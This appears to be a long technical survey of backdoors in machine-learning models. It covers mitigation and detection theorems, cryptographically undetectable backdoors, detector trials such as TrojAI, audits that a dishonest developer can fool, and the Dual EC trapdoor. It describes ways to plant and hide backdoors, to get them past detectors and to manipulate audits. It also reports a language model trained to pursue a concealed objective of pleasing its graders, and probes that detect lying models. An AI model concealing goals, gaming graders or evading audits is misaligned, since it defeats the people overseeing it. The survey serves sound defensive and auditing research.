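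This works only because the errors are scattered at random. Suppose n is 1,000 and a developer makes P wrong whenever the first number is 700. Only 0.1% of inputs give wrong answers, but a buyer who wants to add 700 and 500 will get a wrong answer to 700 + u for every u.

The buyer can avoid this by shifting both numbers. They draw random numbers u and v, ask P for (x + u) + (y + v) and for u + v, and subtract the second answer from the first. Taken alone, each query is a completely random pair, so its chance of an error is at most 15% wherever the developer put the errors. Both answers are therefore right at least 70% of the time. (The buyer has to do the remaining sums without P. That would be pointless for addition, but it makes sense for a function whose formula the buyer doesn't know.)

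A problem is randomly self-reducible if the answer for any input can be computed from the answers for random inputs. Computer scientists have used this idea to correct faulty programs since the 1980s. A developer gains nothing by planting errors on a few chosen inputs, because the buyer can compute the answers for those inputs from the model's answers for random ones.

### The definition of secure mitigation

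Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define a backdoor broadly, as any procedure by which a developer maliciously picks one of the many models that are accurate on average. A mitigator is an efficient algorithm that can query the supplied model f and draw correctly labelled examples from a population D to produce a new model g.

The mitigator is secure for a family of populations if, for each D in the family, there is a fixed distribution of clean models that satisfies two conditions for every f with an error of at most ε₀:

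- The distribution of g is essentially the same as the clean distribution.
- The error of g is at most ε₁, except with negligible probability.

Because the clean distribution depends on D but not on f, the buyer gets essentially the same result from an honest developer as from a dishonest one. In the strictest version of the definition, the two distributions are statistically indistinguishable. The definition ensures that the developer hasn't chosen which applicants g is wrong about, though g may still be wrong about some.

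The buyer can measure f's accuracy with a random test, so they don't have to take it on trust. Mitigation must also require far fewer resources than training a new model, since the buyer could otherwise discard f and start again.

A global mitigator produces a complete new model, while a local one produces only the answer for a single input. In the paper, both kinds need only black-box access to the supplied model.

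### Labels made of a few strong patterns

The global mitigator works on inputs that are lists of n entries, each +1 or −1. Any function of such lists is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the product of some of the entries. For example, a majority vote of three entries is

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2,

which contains four parities with weights of 1/2 or −1/2. A function is Fourier-heavy with threshold τ if every weight is either zero or at least τ in size. The majority vote has τ = 1/2.

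If the true labels are close to such a function, the buyer can clean a model in two steps:

1. Query the supplied model to find all the parities with large weights. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm does this efficiently.
2. Ignore the weights in the supplied model and estimate them again from fresh labelled examples.

The theorem requires the supplied model's mean squared error to be at most (τ/6)². A developer who stays within that limit can shift each weight by at most τ/3. In the majority example, the four real parities keep weights of at least 1/3, and every other parity has a weight of at most 1/6. The search therefore returns the same four parities whatever the developer did, and the new weights come from data the developer doesn't control.

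For some functions, this takes much less computation than learning from examples. Suppose the true label depends on an unknown set of ten entries out of n = 1,000. The mitigator runs in polynomial time, while a standard learning method takes on the order of n^(log n) steps, or 10³⁰ here. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time learning method exists.

But the supplied model must then be extremely accurate. With the theorem's constants, it can be wrong on at most about 3 inputs in 100 million, and a buyer would need roughly 100 million error-free tests to confirm that. The theorem also requires every list of entries to be equally likely, which is not true of loan applications or medical files.

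### Linear and polynomial labels

The local mitigators are for models that predict a number. Suppose the true value is close to a linear function of n variables, and inputs are spread uniformly over a known convex region. The buyer wants a prediction for an input x* that the developer may have targeted.

The buyer draws two random points on a line through x* and evaluates the model at each. A straight line through those two values gives a prediction for x*. The buyer repeats this with other lines and takes the median prediction, so that a few planted errors have no effect. The buyer must choose the points so that each one, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over the region. The developer then can't corrupt many of them without reducing the model's overall accuracy.

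This takes no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't depend on n. But any inaccuracy in the supplied model grows by a factor of about n. In a ball with many dimensions, almost all the volume lies near the surface, so if x* is at the centre, both random points are far from x* and only about 1/n of the radius apart. Extending the line through them back to x* therefore magnifies small errors.

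The theorem allows for a factor of 20n. With 100 inputs, that factor is 2,000, so a buyer who wants every prediction to be within $1,000 needs a supplied model that is within 50 cents on most inputs. The developer can still decide where the prediction falls within the $1,000 margin.

If the noise in the true labels is not malicious, the buyer can use fresh labelled examples to measure and remove this bias. The developer can then affect how much the predictions vary but not their average. The errors also grow more slowly, by about n^0.9 for n inputs (63 for 100 inputs), ignoring constants.

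For a polynomial of degree d, the buyer queries d + 1 points on the line and fits a curve through them. The method is simplest in modular arithmetic, where Alam and Saalmann describe an exact version. For degree 2, if p(t) is the value at step t along the line and x* is at step 0, then

p(0) = 3p(1) − 3p(2) + p(3).

If the model is wrong on at most one input in nine, its answers to all three queries are right at least two-thirds of the time, and repeating the procedure makes the result reliable. With ordinary real numbers, small errors grow by a factor of about (nd²)^d. For 100 inputs (n) and degree 2 (d), this factor is 160,000, ignoring constants. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that growth of this kind, with n raised to a multiple of d, is unavoidable in a closely related problem.

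### When mitigation is no cheaper than learning

All of these results depend on the true labels following a suitable pattern. The developer can choose the model but not the true labels. In some cases, a buyer can test for this pattern on a few examples. In general, the buyer has to assume it, and if the assumption is false, the guarantee no longer holds.

Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If the true labels have no pattern, knowing the label of one input doesn't help predict the label of any other. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that, in this case, a mitigator that uses k labelled examples and q queries can be replaced by a learner that uses on the order of k + q examples and no supplied model. Mitigation therefore saves essentially nothing over learning from scratch, even if the supplied model is perfect.

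It also saves nothing if the method has to work for every distribution of inputs. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2009 that, in that setting, queries to a correct model are no more useful than random labelled examples. Queries can be far more useful for particular distributions, and the Fourier result relies on this.

Where the theorems apply, mitigation may save little in practice. Learning a linear function of 100 inputs takes only roughly 100 labelled examples, which most banks already have. Mitigation would be more valuable for models that are expensive to train, such as language models, but nobody knows whether their tasks have suitable structure. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way.

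### Why smoothing fails against a hostile developer

Randomized smoothing is a better-known way to make a classifier safer without inspecting it. For each input x, the buyer makes many copies, adds separate Gaussian noise to each, runs the model M on them, and takes the most common label.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 what this guarantees. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each entry, and let p be the probability that M gives the winning label to a noisy copy of x. The smoothed decision is then the same for every input within a distance

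R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, R is 1.16 if 99% of the noisy copies get the same label, but only 0.13 if 60% do. More noise can protect a larger area, but it also blurs real differences between inputs.

Smoothing would stop a simple signature backdoor, because the noise makes the signature invalid. But smoothing only guarantees that the decision is stable near x, not that the decision is correct. A developer who wants a wrong decision on one input x* can change M's label on all the inputs around x*. Most of the noisy copies then get the wrong label, and the theorem certifies that label as stable.

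An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal this. Suppose each input consists of 100 independent standard normal numbers, and the buyer adds noise with σ = 0.1. A ball of radius 1.2 around x* contains almost all the noisy copies, but fewer than one in 10⁷⁰ of the inputs the model normally receives. The developer can therefore corrupt the model throughout the ball with no measurable loss of accuracy.

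The linear and polynomial mitigators avoid this problem because each of their queries is a typical input from the whole population. A developer could corrupt most of those queries only by making the model wrong on a large share of all inputs. But smoothing requires only that nearby inputs usually have the same label, so it applies to many more tasks.

### Catching a backdoor when someone uses it

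A buyer might instead wait until someone submits a suspicious input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study whether a defender who has the complete model can recognise an input that triggers a backdoor. They define a game for a class F of yes-or-no functions:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from F.
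2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must disagree with f on x*, but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The random trigger is essential. If the attacker knew x* before choosing f, they could choose an f that answers "yes" only on x* and an f* that answers "yes" only on another random input. Either way, the defender would see a function with one exception and an unrelated input, so no defender could do better than guessing.

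The result depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of F, which measures how flexible the class is. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible combination. It is 1,000 for classifiers that compare a weighted sum of 999 numbers with a threshold.

Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with probability

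max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor, and that no defender can do better. A defender can therefore win reliably only if ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F). If the VC dimension is 1,000, the attacker can take 1,000 equally likely inputs that F can label in every way and change only the trigger's label. This changes one input in 1,000, and the new function looks as ordinary as the original.

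For smaller backdoors, the defender can use the suspect function to label about 1/(5ε) random inputs, train a predictor on these labels, and use it to predict the answer for the submitted input. At least four times in five, the sample contains no input on which the suspect and original functions disagree, so the predictor learns the original function's behaviour. The defender repeats this with new samples and rejects the input if most of the predictions differ from the suspect function's answer.

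If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs. With enough repetitions, the proof then limits the defender's chance of error to about 1.5%.

### From learning to defence

The predictor in that proof can take exponential time. But if F is efficiently learnable, the defender can use the learning algorithm instead. Efficiently learnable here means probably approximately correct (PAC) learnable, which requires a polynomial-time algorithm that can, with high probability, find a nearly correct function from random labelled examples, whatever the distribution of inputs. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable, provided ε is small enough.

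The method doesn't extend to all programs. Christiano and colleagues prove that the class of all polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable, assuming that one-way functions and secure indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker's original function is an obfuscated program that uses a secret key to produce random-looking bits. To plant the backdoor, the attacker does the following:

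- They replace the key with a "punctured" one, which gives the same bits everywhere except on x*. Someone with only this key can't predict the missing bit.
- They write the missing bit into the program separately. The program still behaves exactly as before, so obfuscation hides the change.
- They reverse that bit. Since the correct bit looks random to anyone with only the punctured key, no efficient defender can notice.

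The defender has the entire program and the triggering input, but does barely better than chance. A defender with unlimited computing power would win, because the backdoor affects only one input in 2ⁿ and the VC dimension of these circuits is polynomial in n.

Defence is much easier for decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to run the tree once and reject the input if it reaches an unusually deep leaf.

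Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves and the defender rejects any input that needs more than 20 questions. Each leaf deeper than that receives fewer than one input in a million, so the defender rejects fewer than one ordinary input in 1,000. If the trigger reaches a leaf within 20 questions in both the original and the backdoored tree, then at least one input in 2⁴⁰ (about one in a trillion) follows the same two paths, and the trees disagree on all of those inputs. If a backdoor affects a smaller share of inputs, its trigger must therefore reach a deeper leaf in at least one of the trees. That tree will almost always be the backdoored one, since a random trigger rarely reaches a deep leaf in the original.

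This defence looks at how the model reaches its answer, and it is faster than any learning algorithm for such trees. Doing the same for other kinds of model is harder. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula, found by Thomas Read, that differs from a simple one on a single input. Every gate in Read's formula still receives each combination of its inputs at least one-eighth of the time, so a defender who looked for rare patterns at individual gates would miss the backdoor.

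A real developer can also choose the trigger, which the game does not allow. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system cooperates only when it sees signs that it is in training. They note that the analogy is flawed because such behaviour would not have to work for a randomly chosen trigger.

### When correcting is possible but detecting is not

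*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares two defences against malicious inputs. Detection requires the defender to flag any input on which the model is wrong, while mitigation also allows the defender to answer such an input correctly by other means. Neither defence may flag many ordinary inputs.

For classification, they prove that a defence by detection exists exactly when a defence by mitigation does. A defender who can detect bad inputs can flag those and return the model's answer on the rest. A defender who can mitigate can detect bad inputs by comparing the corrected answer with the model's own. Each input has only one correct label, so if the answers differ and the corrected one is right, the model's is wrong.

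That comparison doesn't work for generative models, because two different replies to the same request can both be good. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task in which mitigation is possible but detection is not, under strong cryptographic assumptions. Every input has a difficulty level k, and a valid answer to it is itself an input of level k + √k or higher. Answering inputs up to level K takes on the order of K training examples.

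An attacker can submit an input, then keep submitting the model's answer as the next input until the model fails. For a model trained on a million examples, this takes on the order of 1,000 rounds. Encryption hides how difficult many inputs are, so the defender can't distinguish the difficult input from an ordinary one. But after receiving the input, the defender can collect fresh examples, on the order of 1,000, and use them to answer it correctly.

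The task is artificial, and the result assumes that the model's trainer is honest. Gluch and Goldwasser say they do not cover developers who plant backdoors, against whom the two defences may not be equivalent even in classification. Still, the construction shows why a buyer of a generative model can't treat every disagreement with a second model as a sign of tampering.

### What each result assumes

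Only the mitigation theorems cover the case where both the model and the input are chosen maliciously, which is what a bank that buys from Snoogle faces. To use them, the bank would need to know that repayment follows one of the required patterns and that applications have the required distribution.

| Result | Developer | Data | Auditor or defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network verification | May be honest or hostile | An exact property and range of inputs | Reads the weights, may need exponential time |
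| Subgroup fairness audit | May be honest or hostile | A sample of people and the model's decisions | Needs no weights, may need exponential time |
| Fourier-heavy mitigation | May supply any sufficiently accurate model | Uniform lists of ±1, labels close to a Fourier-heavy function | Queries the model and has correctly labelled examples |
| Linear and polynomial mitigation | May supply any sufficiently accurate model | Uniform inputs from a known convex region, labels close to a linear function or polynomial | Queries the model, needs labelled examples only to remove bias |
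| Randomized smoothing | Must not corrupt the whole area around an input | Nearby inputs usually have the same label | Queries the model |
| Defence at the moment of use | Must plant a backdoor for a random trigger | Functions from a known, learnable class | Reads the model and has unlabelled inputs |
| Equivalence of detection and mitigation | Honest, but users may be hostile | One correct label for each input | Trains the model and defends it |

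## Experiments in which testers look for planted flaws

The white-box proofs cover networks with one hidden layer, or with a random first layer that training never changes. In 2026, two research groups planted similar flaws in ordinary image classifiers and ran existing detectors on them. In larger trials, the flaws came from ordinary training, and the testers did not know which models were clean.

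### Three detectors and 180 image classifiers

The tests in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* used a small convolutional network, a larger one called ResNet-18, and a Vision Transformer, which adapts the design of language models to images. The researchers trained clean classifiers on pictures of everyday objects, house numbers or traffic signs, then planted a backdoor in a copy of each. They did this ten times for each of the nine combinations of network and picture type, which gave 90 backdoored classifiers and 90 clean ones for comparison.

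All three detectors work backwards from the network to a possible trigger, meaning the change to an input that activates a backdoor. Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest change that sends pictures of any kind to one class. It raises the alarm if one class needs a much smaller change than the others. FeatureRE searches among the network's internal values instead, and UNICORN searches in both places. Adding up the published detection rates gives these totals:

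| Detector | Backdoored classifiers flagged (of 90) | Clean classifiers flagged (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 | 31 |
| FeatureRE | 29 | 28 |
| UNICORN | 28 | 15 |

The results show no sign that Neural Cleanse or FeatureRE can distinguish backdoored classifiers from clean ones. In eight of the nine combinations, FeatureRE flagged either every classifier or none. UNICORN flagged almost twice as many backdoored classifiers as clean ones, but it missed more than two-thirds of the backdoors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large between backdoored and clean classifiers only a few times in a hundred.

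The researchers summarise the results differently, by averaging the absolute difference between the two detection rates across all combinations. They compare this average, 0.12, with a baseline of zero for random guessing. But with only ten classifiers of each kind, random guessing also produces differences by chance. A detector that flagged 30% of classifiers at random would average about 0.16 on this measure.

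For some of these networks, measuring accuracy is a much better test than any of the three detectors. On everyday objects, the clean ResNet-18 classifiers averaged 86.8% accuracy (standard deviation 0.6 points) and the backdoored ones averaged 78.3% (standard deviation 4.3 points). If accuracies roughly follow bell curves, an auditor who rejected every classifier below 85% would catch about 94% of the backdoored ones and reject almost no clean ones. However, the auditor would have to know what accuracy to expect, and the test would be much less useful for the Vision Transformers, which lost only 0.2 to 1.4 points on average.

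The researchers also tried to remove the backdoors by training the altered layers further on a few hundred clean pictures. After 20 passes through the pictures, the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time on two of the three networks for everyday objects, but its success on the ResNet-18 for house numbers fell from 80% to 3%. Accuracy often recovered within a single pass. A dishonest developer could therefore do this training before delivery to hide the loss of accuracy, and on some networks the backdoor would survive. The proof of undetectability would then no longer apply, because it describes the weights before further training.

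### The dispute over the honest comparison

The developer also adds random noise to some of the weights to hide the backdoor. By the theorem, telling a network with both the noise and the backdoor from one with only the noise is at least as hard as sparse PCA, the problem whose assumed hardness also hides the random ReLU backdoor of 2022. If sparse PCA is hard, any efficient test's advantage over random guessing approaches zero as the layers get wider.

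The theorem gives no rate for this, and the advantage need not become negligible in the cryptographic sense. The accuracy test works on particular networks of a fixed size, so its results don't contradict the theorem. But they do show that the theorem gave little protection to some of those networks.

Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that ordinary training does not produce weights with this added noise, so the theorem doesn't compare the backdoored network with any network an honest developer would deliver.

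*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* answers this objection by arguing that whether a classifier has a backdoor depends only on how it classifies inputs. The noise changes almost none of the classifications (the noisy and original networks agreed on 97.2% to 99.97% of test pictures), so a noisy copy of a network without a backdoor also has no backdoor, and a detector that rejects it is mistaken.

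That argument works against an auditor who must never reject a harmless model, but a buyer can reject some harmless models. If honest developers have no reason to add noise, a buyer loses very little by refusing every noisy network, as with obfuscated networks. The theorem doesn't show that the noise itself is hard to find. When the original network is public, the buyer can easily detect changes by subtracting the original weights from the delivered ones. According to the theorem, the buyer still couldn't tell whether those changes include a backdoor.

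### Triggers that also fool clean networks

Eggen and colleagues avoid adding noise by strengthening a direction the network has already learned to use to separate two classes. They tested 16 cases on ResNet-18 and Vision Transformer classifiers, using images of everyday objects and three sets of medical images. In each case, the trigger was meant to make the network mistake one class for another. In one, it made a ResNet-18 classify 98% of images of melanoma, a skin cancer, as a usually harmless growth.

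The same trigger also worked on 57% of the melanoma pictures when the network was clean. Across the 16 cases, the triggers succeeded 93% of the time on backdoored networks and 53% on clean ones. In four cases, the backdoor raised the success rate by ten percentage points or less. These triggers are partly natural adversarial examples, so much of the danger would remain even if the developer had not planted a backdoor.

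Eggen and colleagues tried five standard defences. Fine-pruning removes weights that the network hardly uses on clean pictures, then trains it further. Another defence limits extreme weights, and a third adds noise to all weights. Neural Cleanse and a newer method, SmoothInv, try to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse missed all 16 backdoors. To count as a success, it had to name the right class in at least five of ten runs.

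The researchers conclude that no defence neutralised the backdoor without making the network unusable, but this is too strong for some cases if the clean network is the baseline. For one pair of blood-cell types, the trigger worked on 90% of pictures in the backdoored network and 49% in the clean one. Limiting extreme weights reduced the 90% to 54%, and adding noise reduced it to 55%, with at most a 5% loss of accuracy. Each defence therefore removed most of the backdoor's added effect. In many other cases, the same defences did little.

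Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that no theorem covers these backdoors. The secret direction isn't random, and a tester could estimate it by looking for what separates the two classes. They conjecture that a tester still couldn't tell whether anyone had strengthened that direction, because trained weights already vary strongly along such directions. They also assume that the tester can't train clean networks for comparison. That may be true of a small customer, but a well-funded auditor with suitable data could train dozens of image classifiers of this size.

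### Blind trials in the TrojAI programme

In 2020, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began TrojAI, a programme to develop software that detects backdoors in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the programme's final results.

NIST, the US standards agency, and its partners built sets of clean and backdoored models for a series of rounds. They published some models for practice and kept the others secret. Research teams submitted detection software, which NIST ran on the secret models with no internet connection, so the teams couldn't inspect those models by hand. Because teams could resubmit about every 12 hours and adjust their software to the results, NIST kept another set of models to check for such adjustments.

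The main score was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The most successful approach was to reconstruct the trigger. Reese and colleagues list its results for 17 rounds, whose tasks included classifying images, answering questions and playing simple games. Each round's best team scored at least 0.91 in 15 of them, and the lowest best score was 0.71, for models that detect malicious network traffic. The list covers only rounds in which the approach performed acceptably, somewhat more than half of the total.

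A detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. If the suspicion scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.92 can catch 84% of backdoored models while flagging 16% of clean ones. In a collection of 10,000 models, 100 of them backdoored, it would flag 84 backdoored models and 1,584 clean ones, so about 19 in 20 alarms would be false.

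Some false alarms came from shortcuts that clean models can learn by accident, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker could exploit some of these shortcuts much like a planted trigger.

### Perfect scores on language models

Detectors from four teams scored 1.00 in a 2024 round on language models. One of them was BAIT, from Purdue University and its partners. The backdoors in this round made a model produce a fixed piece of text whenever the trigger appeared. Training a model to do this also makes each word of the text strongly predict the next one, even when the trigger is absent. BAIT tries every possible first word and checks whether the model continues with unusual certainty, so it doesn't need to find the trigger. BAIT scored 1.00 again on a revised version of the round, on its first attempt and without adjustment.

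The test set contained only reliable backdoors. A model with several triggers qualified only if each one worked more than 95% of the time. Testers later ran each team's best detector on 12 models with less reliable triggers. Four of these detectors had scored 1.00 on the original test, and the worst of the four fell to roughly random guessing. Twelve models are too few for precise scores. Less reliable triggers were also not always harder to detect. In an earlier round on question answering, the typical detector's score fell by less than 0.05.

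Detection also depended on how the builders trained the backdoor. In the language-model round, simple classifiers using a model's internal values recognised backdoored behaviour almost perfectly when the planted text always came straight after the trigger, with an average AUC of 0.998, but the average was 0.865 when the text could come anywhere later.

Reese and colleagues found that detectors often fitted the details of one round and needed substantial work before they could handle another kind of model. They also report that removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model remains an unsolved problem. The programme focused mainly on backdoors hidden in the weights, and the report leaves cryptographically secure ones to future research. Its scores therefore don't measure how well detectors find flaws that a developer designed using the proofs.

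### A language model with a hidden objective

A planted flaw need not have a trigger. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a goal it would not reveal. The goal was to do whatever the model believed the automatic graders used in training would rate highly, including things the graders rewarded by mistake.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send text to the model and read its replies, did not find it.

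The result supports giving auditors more access, but it comes from one model, and only one team had limited access. The successful teams received the weights and the data together, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. The training data included material that taught the model about the graders' mistakes, and a team could find it by searching. A developer who had planted an objective could remove such material before handing over the data.

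### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied the auditor's resources separately. They simulated the auditor with a small neural network, called a probe, which learns an audit task from examples with known answers. They then gave the probe different amounts of three things:

- access, from the model's final answer alone to the values in its hidden layers;
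- data, measured by the number of queries or transcripts;
- computing power, measured by the size of the probe.

They ran each combination 64 times on each of three tasks. For the first, they trained 1,650 small classifiers, and the probe had to estimate the gap between each classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. For the second, they trained another 1,500, and the probe had to detect answers that the developer had swapped. For the third, the probe had to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights.

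| Audit task | More access | More data | More computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap (average error) | Reduces it by 0.01–0.03 | Reduces it by 0.04–0.10 with larger probes | Reduces it by 0.02–0.10 |
| Swapped answers (AUC) | Raises it from 0.50 to about 0.69 | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Lies (AUC) | First hidden layer adds 0.13, each further one at most 0.01 | Adds 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 with the most data |

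Access to more than the model's outputs adds little to the fairness audit, because the gap is the difference between the two groups' average outputs. The auditor mainly needs enough outputs. If the auditor compares the averages of yes-or-no answers, 10,000 queries split equally between the groups give a standard error of at most one percentage point.

A little access to a model's hidden layers helped probes detect lies more than a large amount of data did. Probes given 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers had an average AUC of 0.90. Those given only 100 transcripts and the hidden layer closest to the output averaged 0.92, and those given 3,000 transcripts and that layer averaged 0.98. Results differed greatly between models. Probes that used only the text of the replies scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma, so a rule about access that suits one model may be wrong for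 another.

Many of the published results are from whichever of the 64 runs scored best on the test set. A real auditor couldn't identify that run because they wouldn't know the answers. But a better method than these probes might achieve more with the same resources.

The probes were trained on transcripts in which the instructions told a model to deceive. Their most important limitation appeared when Goyal and colleagues tested them on other kinds of lies, such as a model denying that it knew something when the user had stated a harmful purpose. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a 2026 benchmark of honest and dishonest replies from language models.

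With the most data and full access, the average AUC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on new kinds. On one new kind, probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. More training data often slightly worsened results on new kinds, probably because the probes had learned features specific to the familiar kind.

None of the three tasks involved a planted backdoor, so the rates at which one resource could replace another don't apply to finding a backdoor. For the signature backdoor, no feasible number of queries can replace access to the weights.

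### When the developer controls the answers

An auditor who can only submit queries has to trust that the answers come from the model. In the second task, the developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The model classified that input the opposite way with about the same confidence, so the false answer looked plausible.

The probe could not detect the swap from the final classification alone, however many queries it made. Access to the model's confidence and hidden layers helped, but the average AUC still reached only about 0.69. The simulated developer was also fairly careless, passing on the real internal values for the wrong input. A developer who invented consistent values for the correct input would be harder to catch.

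Goyal and colleagues did not give the probe the model's weights. An auditor who has the weights can run the model on x and compare the result with the developer's answer, which exposes every swap that changes the classification. This works only if the weights belong to the model that customers use.

Suppose a bank approves 60% of applicants from one group and 40% from another, and a regulator queries the bank's model with 500 applications from each. If the bank recognises the regulator's queries, it can change 100 rejections in the second group to approvals. The regulator then measures no gap, while the bank treats real applicants as before.

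A regulator might require the bank to keep using a model that agrees with every answer it gave in the audit. Godinot and colleagues analysed this situation in *Under Manipulations, Are Some AI Models Harder to Audit?* (2024). If the bank's model is a simple formula with a few adjustable numbers, well-chosen queries can determine almost everything about it. But a large neural network can fit almost any set of answers, so the bank could train one that agrees with all 1,000 audit answers and treats everyone else however the bank likes. Godinot and colleagues proved that for models flexible enough to fit any data, no method of choosing queries is better than random sampling. In their experiments, more flexible models were also harder to audit reliably.

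An auditor who knows some of the correct answers may also catch the bank by measuring its accuracy. If the original decisions were accurate, changing 100 of 1,000 answers introduces up to 100 errors, so a regulator who knows which applicants repaid their loans would see accuracy fall by up to ten percentage points. *Robust ML Auditing Using Prior Knowledge*, published in 2025 by Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, works out when this check succeeds.

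The regulator's knowledge has to be private, because if it comes from a public dataset, the bank can prepare answers that look both fair and accurate on those cases. Even with private knowledge, some manipulation can go unnoticed, because honest models also make mistakes. A bank that changed only 20 answers would reduce measured accuracy by at most two percentage points, which a regulator might attribute to ordinary differences between models. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues ran experiments on two standard datasets to measure how much unfairness a developer could hide before the auditor noticed.

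### What a high detection rate leaves open

If a detector finds 98% of the backdoors in a trial like TrojAI, that rate applies only to backdoors made the same way as those in the trial. An error rate from random testing is likewise limited to the kind of cases tested.

Detectors succeed when the method of planting a flaw has a side effect they can measure. BAIT relies on the model's unusual certainty about a fixed text, and Neural Cleanse relies on the unusually small change to an input that makes the model choose one particular class. The cryptographic constructions leave no such side effect for an efficient test to use if their assumptions hold. In that case, a detector that raises false alarms on 5% of clean models will flag about 5% of models with an undetectable backdoor, even if it finds 98% of ordinary backdoors.

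A dishonest developer may not need cryptography to get a backdoored model past an auditor. A developer who can run the auditor's detector, for example because it is public, can test each model before delivery and build another if the detector finds the backdoor. Against a detector that catches 84% of backdoored models, this takes about six attempts on average, if the attempts are independent. Detector makers had no similar advantage in NIST's tests, because NIST kept its test models secret from them.

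The proofs show that a developer with the right skills could plant such a flaw in certain kinds of model, but they don't show that these flaws are common or give a probability that anyone has planted one. Planting one can also have drawbacks, such as the lower accuracy of many of the altered image classifiers. Reese and colleagues write that attackers have used few of the known methods of tampering with AI models on a large scale.

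Running a detector on many models can't show how common an undetectable flaw is, because the detector will flag about the same share of models whether none of them contain the flaw or half of them do. Any estimate would have to rely on other evidence, such as a developer's internal records or an input that someone used to activate a backdoor.

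## Observed cases: a certified random-number generator and mortgage securities

Cryptographers have already dealt with a certified product whose designer may have kept a secret key to it. In 2006, NIST published a standard for random-number generators that included Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), a design from the US National Security Agency (NSA). No test established whether the NSA could predict the generator's output, and the best evidence came from leaked documents.

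### Two published constants

Encryption software gets its secret numbers from a pseudorandom generator. The generator keeps an internal state, which it updates at each step and uses to compute an output. The software uses some outputs as secret keys and sends others openly over the network. An eavesdropper who could work out the state from an openly sent output could predict later keys.

Dual EC computes both its output and its next state with one-way functions and two published constants, P and Q. The constants are points on an elliptic curve, but the idea also works with ordinary remainders. In that version, the output for a state s is the remainder when Qˢ is divided by a prime, and the next state is the remainder when Pˢ is divided by the same prime. With the prime 23, Q = 5 and P = 10, a state of 7 gives an output of 17 and a next state of 14.

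The eavesdropper sees only the output, 17. Suppose whoever published the constants first picked a secret number d = 3 and set P = Qᵈ, which is 10. Cubing the output gives 17³ = 4,913, which leaves a remainder of 14. This is the next state, because (Qˢ)ᵈ = (Qᵈ)ˢ = Pˢ. Anyone who knows d can now compute the next output, 13, and every later one.

With such small numbers, anyone could find d by trial. At Dual EC's standard size of 256 bits, finding d from P and Q would require breaking elliptic-curve cryptography in general. Dual EC also drops 16 bits of each result before releasing it, but someone who knows d only has to try 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits.

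In their 2007 slides *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, Shumow and Ferguson point out that such a number exists for the standard's constants however the designer chose them. Every version of Dual EC therefore has a trapdoor, and its security depends on nobody knowing that number. A designer who picks d at random and derives Q from it gets exactly the same distribution of constants as one who picks Q at random. An auditor with unlimited computing power could calculate d, but still couldn't tell whether the designer knew it. The cancellation that Bogdanov and colleagues plant in a network's first layer has nearly the same property.

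### From the first questions to the withdrawal

In *Dual EC*, Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) trace how the generator became a standard. In October 2004, John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented the design at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. That private key opens the trapdoor. He added that someone could have generated Q openly, but that the NSA "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

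Two researchers at Certicom, a Canadian cryptography company, described the trapdoor in a patent application in January 2005. NIST issued the standard in June 2006 anyway. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft brought the problem to wide attention at a conference in August 2007. NIST kept Dual EC, writing that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers. But examining the constants could not have produced such evidence, even if someone did have the secret numbers.

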